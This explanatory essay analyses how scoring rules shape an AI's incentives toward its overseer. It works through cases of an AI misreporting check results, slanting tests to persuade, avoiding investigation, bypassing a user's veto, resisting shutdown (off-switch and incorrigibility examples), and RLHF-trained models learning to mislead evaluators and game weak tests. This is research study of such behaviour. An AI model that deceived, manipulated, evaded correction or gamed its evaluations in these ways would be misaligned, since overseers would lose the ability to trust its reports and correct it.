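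Suppose the overseer gives working code a weight of +5 and a security flaw a weight of −10, and the AI doesn't know these weights. She rates three programs.

| Program | True features | Features she believes in | Her rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a flaw | Works | +5 | −5 |
| B | Works | Works | +5 | +5 |
| C | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −5 | −5 |

If an AI sees only the overseer's ratings of A and B and assumes she notices everything, it will conclude that flaws don't matter to her. If it knows she missed the flaw in A, it will conclude that working code is worth +5 to her, but it won't yet know how much flaws matter. Her rating of C then shows that a flaw is worth −10, so the AI can value A at −5, although she rated it at +5.

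Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the overseer's ratings and beliefs together determine the true value of everything the AI might do. The model is incomplete with only A and B, since the AI could give flaws any weight without contradicting a rating, but adding C makes it complete. They prove that a model is complete if we can build the true feature list of every possible behaviour by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists she believes behaviours have. Here, "has a flaw" is what she believes about C minus what she believes about A. She has to notice each kind of problem some of the time, but she doesn't have to judge every case correctly.

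In one example, a child rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Since the AI knows which features the child sees in each story, it can work out that the child likes non-linear storytelling (+2) and scariness (+1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

An AI will rarely know exactly which concepts the overseer uses, but Lang and Forré show that it can use its own instead if there is a suitable linear translation, in which each of the overseer's features is a weighted sum of the AI's features. For instance, if the AI distinguishes memory errors from exposed passwords and the overseer has a single concept of a flaw that covers both, her "flaw" is the sum of the two. If she counts something as a flaw only when both occur together, the AI would need a further feature for the combination, because a weighted sum that is 0 for either one alone is also 0 for the pair.

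The same translation has to turn the AI's account of her beliefs into her actual beliefs. If she never notices exposed passwords, that account must leave them out. Replacing her concepts with the AI's can create a new ambiguity. The AI can learn from her ratings of memory errors how much she dislikes flaws, but it treats exposed passwords as a separate feature and can't learn their weight from any of her ratings. Lang and Forré prove that replacing her concepts with a set that can express them never reduces the ambiguity and may increase it.

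Lang and Forré propose using the internal states of a large AI model as the true features. To represent the overseer's beliefs, they would use an adapted copy of the model, perhaps one prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. Designers would find the weights that best predict the overseer's ratings from the copy's internal states, then apply those weights to the original model's internal states. Lang and Forré describe the adapted copy as the most speculative part. A model can imitate a person's answers while its internal states still reflect information the person lacks.

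This work mainly helps the mixed rule, which needs the overseer's values in a form that the AI can apply to what actually happens. It also shows how that rule could mishandle the ghost example. Suppose the overseer rates an honest act at +10 because she believes it pleases the ghosts, and she puts all the weight on pleasing ghosts. Nothing the AI does can please a ghost, so the AI calculates the true value of honesty as 0. That is correct for her current weights, but Demski's point was that she would want to reconsider them.

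### Concepts that survive translation

The proposals so far need someone to supply a translation or to assume that one exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one person can be certain that her concept has a counterpart in another's model, whatever that model contains. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. The overseer explains the connection between them with a latent variable Λ_H, and the AI explains it with Λ_R. The theorem uses three conditions:

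- Agreement on observables: the overseer and the AI give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: once you know the latent variable, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. This must hold for Λ_H in her model and for Λ_R in the AI's.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ_H, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, the overseer can be sure that Λ_H is a function of Λ_R if and only if Λ_H is a natural latent.

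Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions. You can work out the temperature from either one, and once you know it, knowing X₁ barely helps you predict X₂. Any model that fully explains what the regions have in common must therefore contain enough information to work out the temperature, even if it has no variable with that name.

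The proof starts from the fact that Λ_R accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ_H on their own, then Λ_H is part of what they have in common, so Λ_R must determine it. For the other direction, the AI could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, since both choices satisfy mediation. The overseer can therefore be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ_H, which is the redundancy condition.

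The result also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits of remaining uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If all biases were equally likely at the start, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the coin's exact bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. If the overseer thinks in terms of "mostly heads" and the AI thinks in terms of exact biases, the AI can therefore almost always work out whether she would say "mostly heads".

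Whether depression passes this test depends on how we divide up the world. If X₁ is a person's sleep and X₂ is their mood, it fails. Poor sleep alone doesn't show that someone is depressed, and if sleep and mood affect each other directly, they remain correlated even when we know that the person is depressed. But Wentworth and Lorell also discuss systems in which one part of the state persists while the rest keeps changing. If reinforcing symptoms keep a person in the same condition for months, records from January and April might each reveal that condition and otherwise be mostly unrelated. Depression would then be roughly a natural latent between the two months. The happiness of ghosts that leave no trace fails however we divide up the world, because no observation determines it.

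Natural latents would help the mixed rule most, since they guarantee that the AI's model contains enough to calculate what the overseer values. She and the AI need to make the same predictions only about X₁ and X₂, so this requirement doesn't exclude cases where the two rules differ. For example, they could establish what "temperature" means from ordinary gases, then use the concept in a plan whose results they dispute.

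The theorem doesn't identify which of the AI's variables the overseer means, and Wentworth and Lorell say that finding the right match remains hard work. Exact natural latents are also uncommon, and some pairs of observables don't have even an approximate one. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that researchers have worked through too few examples and have only loosely connected them to the mathematics. One reader suggested testing the theory on chairs, which vary greatly in form and may have little in common except that one person can sit on them.

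### Whether AI systems' concepts match ours

Wentworth and Lorell think that different minds largely converge on the same concepts in practice. Part of their evidence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, even when some learn from images and others from text.

Later work has weakened this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity tend to rise with a model's size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match to report. To correct for this, the paper measured how much similarity was left after shuffling the inputs, so that one model's representation of an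 item was paired with another model's representation of a different item. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

Agreement about neighbours is less likely to arise by chance. If we compare each item's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,001 items, unrelated models will share only 1% of them on average. But researchers still disagree about what the contrast means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they look at local or overall structure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which tests dozens of vision and language models, similarly attributes the conflicting results to different standards for what counts as a match.

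These studies compare AI models with each other, but an overseer needs to know whether an AI's concepts match hers. Results on that question depend on how finely researchers compare the concepts. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a study by Du and colleagues, who used 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects. People and two AI models had judged which of several objects was the odd one out. The researchers described each group's judgments with 66 dimensions, such as whether an object is related to animals, and found that the models' dimensions aligned strongly with people's.

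Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, got more mixed results when they compared over 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped the items by the similarity of their internal representations in each model, then scored how well the groups matched human categories, with 0 as chance and 1 as a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' basic representations of words and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model by today's standards, reached 0.60. But the models were poor at predicting how typical people find each member of a category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2.

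*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgments of sensible sentences agreed fairly well with people's, but the patterns of similarity behind those judgments agreed substantially less. The agreement between models' and people's patterns was also lower than the agreement among people.

These results don't rule out a good translation. The odd-one-out study used ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model, and Shani and colleagues couldn't examine the strongest commercial models because their analysis required access to internal representations. A model might also judge typicality well when asked, even if a simple measurement of its internal states doesn't show this. But the results are a reason for caution about the mixed rule, because two concepts can agree on nearly every ordinary case and differ on unusual ones,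 and an AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcome may well find an unusual one.

Reading a concept from a model is also different from controlling it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that individual features inside language models usually respond to only one concept, but that each concept is spread across many features. Changing a single feature often affected several concepts. Lang and Forré's proposal can still hold, because it only needs to read concepts and allows each to be a sum of many features. But finding a feature that responds to "honesty" doesn't give designers a way to adjust honesty alone.

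### When the AI's acts do not fit her model

The overseer-belief rule takes both its probabilities and its utilities from the overseer, so it doesn't have to translate her values into the AI's model, as the mixed rule does. But it does have to translate the AI's acts into her model, because she must say what would happen if the AI followed a given policy, and she can't do this if the policy involves things she has no concept of. Wentworth considered having an AI describe its possible acts and asking the overseer to rank them. He thought this would work only if she had enough computing power to predict their effects and an accurate model of the world that could represent every act.

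An overseer can approve a treatment she doesn't understand if she trusts the AI's report that it will cure depression. But the report can cover only what the AI can express in concepts she understands. Suppose a new treatment has effects that she understands and values at +40, and another effect that the AI can't explain to her. If the AI leaves out that other effect, she will approve the treatment on incomplete information.

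If the AI instead reports that it found no counterpart for the effect, as it would under Wentworth's method, she can take this into account. Suppose she thinks one in ten untranslatable effects is a disaster worth −1,000 and the rest are harmless. The treatment then scores 40 − 100 = −60 by her beliefs, and the AI doesn't use it. If she thinks the AI's safety checks leave only a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the treatment scores 40 − 10 = +30, and the AI uses it. She doesn't have to understand the effect to make this judgment, but she does need an estimate of how often such effects turn out badly.

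This doesn't protect her from a translation that is wrong but raises no warning. If the AI reports that patients will be happier, and its concept of happiness includes some states she would call numbness, she will score an outcome that won't happen. To use the overseer-belief rule, she therefore still needs some evidence that the words in the AI's reports mean what she takes them to mean. She could test this by asking the AI about cases she can judge herself, and the low typicality correlations suggest including many unusual ones.

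## What each scoring rule gives the AI reason to do

Even if the overseer and the AI mean the same things by their words, the AI may have reason to mislead her. Its policy determines whether it carries out a plan, what it investigates, what it tells her and what it does when she orders it to stop. An AI that picks its policy by a scoring rule will do whatever scores best in all of these matters.

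The overseer-belief rule scores policies using beliefs fixed before the AI does anything. The overseer's prior already implies how she should respond to any evidence, so the AI can't raise a policy's score by changing her mind. But her prior is hard to learn, and designers may find it easier to ask her how good each act looks after the AI has reported to her. The score then depends on what she believes at that point, which the AI can influence. Suppose the AI runs the check on the plan and truthfully reports "good". She gives the plan an 82% chance of working and scores trying it at about +45. If the AI also reported a "good" result from a second, independent check that it never ran, and she believed it, her probability would rise to 95% and the score to about +86, even though the plan would be no better.

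### Gathering evidence

Under the mixed rule, the AI that starts out 95% sure of the plan gains nothing from the check if it can act alone, because it would try the plan after either result. The check becomes useful if the overseer can veto the plan. She starts out 50% sure and will refuse unless she sees evidence, so the AI expects 0 without the check. If it runs the check and reports the result honestly, she will approve the plan after "good", so it expects 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 200 = 83.5.

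The AI therefore has reason to run the check even at a high cost. An AI that follows the overseer-belief rule values the same check at only 25, whether or not the overseer has a veto. If the check cost 40, the first AI would run it, even though the overseer would expect a net loss of 15.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies this motive in a more general model. A decision maker has to choose a number, and she and her adviser both want it to be as close as possible to an unknown true value. They start with different estimates of that value and know that they disagree. The adviser can work to find evidence, which he can withhold but not falsify.

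Suppose her estimate is 0 and his is 10, and a piece of evidence moves each estimate halfway towards the value of the evidence. Evidence of 4 would move her to 2 and him to 7. He shows it to her, because 2 is closer to 7 than 0 is. Evidence of −4 would move her to −2 and him to 3, so he keeps quiet, because 0 is closer to 3 than −2 is. She can guess that his silence may mean he is hiding something, so she will lower her estimate a little even when he has nothing to show.

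An adviser who disagrees with her thus has two reasons to work harder than one who agrees. He expects the evidence to change her mind, since he thinks she is wrong, and having evidence to show protects him from her suspicion. Che and Kartik prove that she does best to choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least slightly, because a small disagreement makes him work noticeably harder and she loses very little from the evidence he hides. If she hands the decision over to him, he no longer needs to persuade her and both reasons disappear, as they do for an AI that acts alone under the mixed rule.

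### Misleading an overseer whose values the AI shares

An AI that can misreport results has more options than Che and Kartik's adviser. Suppose the AI with the 95% prior can choose a rule for reporting the check, and the overseer knows the rule. It could report "good" after every good result and a third of the bad ones. She would then hear "good" for about 93% of plans that work and 47% of plans that fail. Hearing "good" would raise her probability that the plan works to exactly two-thirds, just enough for her to be willing to approve it.

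| What the AI reports | Score by the AI's beliefs | Score by the overseer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she refuses | 0 | 0 |
| The true result | 83.5 | 25 |
| "Good" for all good results and a third of bad ones | 84 | 0 |
| "Good" every time, and she wrongly trusts it | 85 | −50 |

The AI has a motive to mislead the overseer even though they place the same values on success and failure. It thinks most plans with a bad result would work anyway, so it believes it is saving her from mistakes. The motive is weak because the slanted rule gains the AI only half a point by its own beliefs, and even a mild aversion to lying would keep it honest. But the same rule loses her 25 points by her beliefs, and the motive gets stronger as the AI's prior rises. An AI that started out 99.9% sure would gain almost 10 points by always saying "good" to an overseer who trusted it.

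If the AI's prior were below about 94%, it would agree with the overseer that a plan should be dropped after a bad result, so it would have no reason to hide that result. It would also have no reason to hide a bad result if the check were perfect, because the two would then agree about the plan whatever the check showed.

Among the options in this table, an AI that follows the overseer-belief rule reports the true result, because that scores highest by the overseer's beliefs. But it might mislead an overseer who updates badly. Suppose she accepts that the check is as accurate as described, but mistakenly raises her probability to only 60% after "good". She will then veto every plan that the AI reports honestly, so honesty scores 0. If the AI invents a second "good" result and she makes the same mistake again, she reaches 69% and approves. This lie scores 25 by her own prior, correctly updated.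 Scoring by fixed beliefs therefore removes the motive to lie that comes from different priors, but not the one that comes from her errors. The AI will stay honest here only if she values not being deceived at more than 25 points.

### Persuasion without lies

If the AI's score depends on what the overseer believes later, a ban on lying is not enough. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how someone can influence another person just by choosing which honest test to run. In the paper's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from the project, and the actual benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2.

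| Benefit | Politician's probability | Bureaucrat's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician only 1.1. To raise his effort, she runs a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls from 1.7 to 1.5. If it isn't, the benefit must be 1 or 2, and since he thinks 2 is five times as likely, his effort rises to 1.83. She sees a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects an average effort of 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8. He sees only a 60% chance, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, as before. If the test revealed the exact benefit, she would expect his effort to average only 1.1.

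The test never produces a false result, and the bureaucrat knows exactly how it works. Alonso and Câmara prove that when one party acts on their expectation and there are at least three possibilities, the other party can gain from such a test for almost every pair of priors. The politician's goals differ from the bureaucrat's because she wants effort for its own sake, but an AI scored on the overseer's later opinion of its work has goals like hers.

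Such an AI may also have reason not to investigate. Suppose it privately gives the plan a 20% chance, and its score rises with the overseer's confidence in the plan. It then expects that running the check and reporting honestly would lower her confidence from 50% to 35% on average, so it would prefer not to run the check. An AI that starts at 95% expects the same check to raise her confidence to 72%. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) generalises this: someone who gains from another person's optimism prefers less informative tests when that person already holds the more favourable view, provided that better results on the tests are always better news. The politician's test is an exception, because it groups the best and worst possibilities together.

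Disagreement does not always lead to concealment. *Slow persuasion* (2019) models one party releasing information to another over time. If they disagree only because their priors differ, and information is valuable, the informed party reveals everything if it is patient enough. So an AI that shares the overseer's values and expects to work with her for years may have reason to be open. This result is less helpful when she has to decide on a single plan today.

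### When honest information harms the overseer

An informed AI can harm the overseer even when it shares her prior and her values and tells only the truth. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes games between a defender and an attacker in which this happens. In these games, the AI shares the defender's goals, and the attacker knows the AI is there.

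In one game, the world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess. At the same time, the attacker chooses move L or R. Each cell lists the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

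Without the AI, the defender declines to guess because it is too risky. The attacker expects this and plays R, so the defender gets 3. Suppose the AI can see the state and tell the defender privately. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is worth one more to the defender than declining, so the AI always tells her the state and she always guesses correctly. The attacker expects this too and switches to L, so the defender gets 2 instead of 3 in both states.

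The loss is larger in a game where the AI can only speak publicly. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can see which it is and can prove it.

| Attacker's choice | If she is strong | If she is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 for her, −2 for him | −10 for her, 3 for him |
| Minor attack | 2 for her, 1 for him | 2 for her, 2 for him |
| None | 3 for her, 2 for him | 3 for her, 0 for him |

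Without the AI, the attacker doesn't know whether she is strong or weak. A major attack is worth 0.5 to him on average, a minor one 1.5 and no attack 1, so he makes a minor attack and she gets 2. If the AI sees that she is strong, it says so, because he will then leave her alone and she will get 3. He can therefore infer from its silence that she is weak, and he responds with a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5.

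In both games, the harm comes from the AI choosing its message after it has seen the state. An AI that chose its whole policy beforehand would avoid the harm under either rule, provided the attacker could predict that policy. Everyone starts with the same prior, so it would make no difference whose beliefs the AI used. If the AI committed to saying nothing, the overseer would do as well as she would without it. She could do even better if it shared what it saw only some of the time. In the first game, if it told her the state in a random 40% of cases, the attacker would still prefer R, and she would get 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4 on average. An AI that scored each message by its latest information would cause the harm under either rule. As in Omega's coin game, when the AI chooses matters more here than which rule it uses.

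### Accepting correction

The usual argument that an AI would let people switch it off assumes they know something it doesn't. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act, shut itself down, or ask a human, who can then switch it off. Suppose it thinks an act is equally likely to be worth +100 or −200 to her, and that she knows which. Acting scores −50 and shutting down scores 0. Asking scores +50, because she will allow the act only if it is worth +100.

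If the AI already knew what the overseer wanted, it would gain nothing by asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human who sometimes chooses badly between nearly equal options. In its model, the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities.

But the overseer and the AI with the 95% prior disagree about facts, not values. If the check comes out "bad" and she orders the AI to stop, it learns nothing from her order, because it already knows the result and how she responds to it. The plan is now worth about −167 by her beliefs, but the AI still expects to gain about 11 by going ahead. Under the mixed rule, it therefore has reason to get around her veto if doing so would lose little of that gain.

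*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake in the AI's design can have the same effect. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) In its example, an AI chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky act's value and can advise the AI. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the AI counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An AI with this error always takes the risky act, whatever the human tells it. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose overall, however well she advises the AI.

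A shutdown button helps only if the AI is forced to obey it, because the faulty AI expects to do better by ignoring it. With obedience forced, the human can tell the AI to take the safe act and shut it down if it takes the risky one, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the AI can find a route on which the button doesn't work, the faulty version will take it. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problems as a sign error, and argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the system, not on everything else being right.

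### Private information and the off switch

An AI can have reason not to defer even if its design contains no mistakes. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its main example is an AI that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

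| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she does best to refuse if she has version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers, but they also get the +3 from legacy code on version 1.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well.

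The user and the AI share a prior and want the same outcomes, so the policy that sometimes bypasses her scores highest under both rules. Given her own beliefs and these payoffs, she should want that policy too. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about. If she also values being asked, for example, the best policy could be different.

They prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, telling her more can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks her before running the code. If she can see the whole number, the AI's best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to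 4/3, but the AI bypasses her half the time.

Communication has similar effects. If the AI can tell her everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to her. If it can send only a limited message, letting it say slightly more can make it defer less. These results assume that she understands the AI's policy and can infer something from being asked. If she ignores what she could infer, giving her more information can even lower the payoff for both of them. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an AI in an assistance game would shut down whenever a vigilant human would want it to, including that the AI knows what she has observed. To rely on such results, an overseer therefore has to know how information is divided between her and the AI, as well as whether they share values.

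### Fully updated deference

Even an AI that starts out uncertain may eventually have little left to learn from people. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an objection on this against the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which was founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and hopes that assistance games will make advanced AI safe. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection.

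Suppose an AI thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers the two equally likely. Guessing would score 50. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want without its help, which it might value at 70. The argument for deference was that 70 is better than 50. But the AI could also resist being switched off, find out which they want, and make it, which might score 95. If people want neither, the result is a disaster, and learning more won't prevent it because the AI considers only these two possibilities.

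Russell replied that such an AI would have to give zero probability to what people really want. He said designers should use a prior broad enough to avoid this, so that the AI would remain cautious and keep asking permission. He also doubted that it could safely resist shutdown while it gathered information, because it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, and people might have good reason to stop it. If its goals ended up only 0.1% different from people's, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

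Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence won't settle its remaining doubts. It can foresee reaching that point, so it has reason to protect itself now. He also expected that any value-learning rule people know how to state would end up far from their real values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needed correction, but it wouldn't make the AI accept correction.

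According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree mainly about whether the AI could end up with mistaken beliefs about people's values that nothing could correct. Under the mixed rule, the AI with the 95% prior poses a further problem because it has the overseer's values right but still sees no reason to obey her.

As Demski suggested, the overseer-belief rule can lead even a confident AI to accept correction. Suppose the AI is certain that it is working properly and that continuing is worth +100, but the overseer orders it to stop. She believes that when she gives such an order, there is an 80% chance that the AI has gone wrong and that continuing is worth −200. Ignoring the order scores +100 by the AI's beliefs and 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 200 = −140 by hers, so an AI that uses her beliefs stops.

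This works only if the AI is right about what the overseer believes. A fault might also make it conclude that she trusts it completely and carry on. Carey's argument for a separate shutdown mechanism therefore applies to both rules. Another possibility is to give some aims absolute priority over others. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Nayebi has developed such a framework, and that it provably meets standard criteria for accepting correction without requiring the AI to be uncertain about people's preferences.

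### What the overseer sees when she gives the score

Designers often train an AI by having an overseer score its behaviour, instead of writing a scoring rule into it. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an overseer who scores each act by its expected utility and an AI that picks the act it expects to score highest, so both must use some decision theory. Oesterheld shows that what the overseer sees when she gives the score determines whose theory the AI ends up following.

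In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an overseer who sees how much money the AI has won scores the AI by that amount. Her decision theory then has no effect, because she has nothing left to estimate. An AI that reasons causally takes both boxes, and one that reasons evidentially takes only the closed box.

Now suppose she sees which boxes the AI took but not what was in them. If she reasons evidentially, she scores taking only the closed box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. Any AI that aims for a high score will then take only the closed box, even if it reasons causally. If she reasons causally, she always scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher, so any such AI will take both.

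Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the AI to follow the overseer's decision theory should have her score each act before she sees anything new about its results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning.

A similar point seems to hold for beliefs, though Oesterheld's model does not cover it because its overseer knows everything the AI knows. If the overseer scores the original plan after seeing whether it worked, an AI that is 90% sure of success expects +70 and goes ahead, as under the mixed rule. If she scores the decision in advance, the AI can predict that trying will get −50, so it does not try the plan, as under the overseer-belief rule. Unlike simply trusting the AI, scoring by results can correct its overconfidence. If it is 90% sure of plans that work half the time, it will score −50 on average when it tries them, and training will discourage it from trying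 more. But this requires many plans, and she must be able to see and judge their results correctly.

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* proposes an AI that always takes the act it expects its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. An act has to look good to both the AI and the overseer, so the AI's decisions can only be as good as the weaker of the two allows. The overseer can compensate by taking more time, using powerful computers or getting help from other AIs. The proposal is meant to give the AI no reason to manipulate her judgments, because it only predicts her rating of the present act and doesn't plan how to get higher ratings later.

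The overseer's ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake, not just which act is best. Suppose the AI thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best act 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so the AI drives across. If she instead gives 1 for crossing safely, 0.9 for waiting and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of about −0.01, so the AI waits.

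### Training against evaluators who know less

Many language models have learned from people's later beliefs about their work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing.

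The researchers trained small, 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Its reward came from a model of human judgments, either on this task or on chatbot answers in general. In the second, it wrote programs and got a reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because the researchers had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

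| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The models had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not being lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

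Training reinforced whatever won the evaluators' approval. Nobody had told these models to deceive, and they needn't have had any views about what their evaluators ought to believe. The results show that ordinary training can lead models to mislead people, but they are weak evidence of how often today's systems do so, because these models are small by current standards and the evaluators had little time and no AI help.

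Rewarding correct answers works only where someone can find out which answers are correct. *MONA* (2025) proposes a method for tasks with many steps, where a model might do something early that makes a bad result look good later. In ordinary training, an early step gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, each step earns only its immediate reward and the overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects.

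Suppose a model writes weak tests in its first step so that its faulty program will pass them in the second and earn a reward of 100. Ordinary training can credit the first step with that reward. Under MONA, the first step earns no more than the overseer thinks weak tests are worth, so the model has no reason to learn a long strategy whose purpose she can't see. It can still exploit her mistakes about a single step, but *MONA* treats these as easier to deal with. Like the overseer-belief rule, the method in effect uses the overseer's beliefs about the long-term future, and it shares the drawback that a good strategy she doesn't understand earns nothing extra.

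Another approach is to tell the model how easily its evaluator can be swayed, in the hope that it will learn to flatter only evaluators who reward flattery. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests this on single-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and a 7-billion-parameter model judges whether it is correct. During training, the model gets some reward for agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong, and a label shows how large this reward is. After training, the researchers set the label to a value the model never saw in training, which means that agreement alone earns nothing. They compare the model with one that had no labels and one whose labels were shuffled. Like Lang and Forré's belief models, this approach requires designers to know how their evaluators go wrong, which is much easier for addition than for judging a plan.

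Other work tries to score answers without relying on the evaluator's opinion of them. Peer prediction rewards an answer for how well it helps to predict what other participants say, so the participants don't have to judge whether it is true. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tried this on language models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Training with peer prediction made deceptive models more accurate. When the model being judged was much more capable than the participants, peer prediction also identified honest models better than a language model judge did, and it became harder to deceive as this gap widened. If this also holds for people, an overseer who knows much less than her AI may still be able to give it a reason to tell her the truth.
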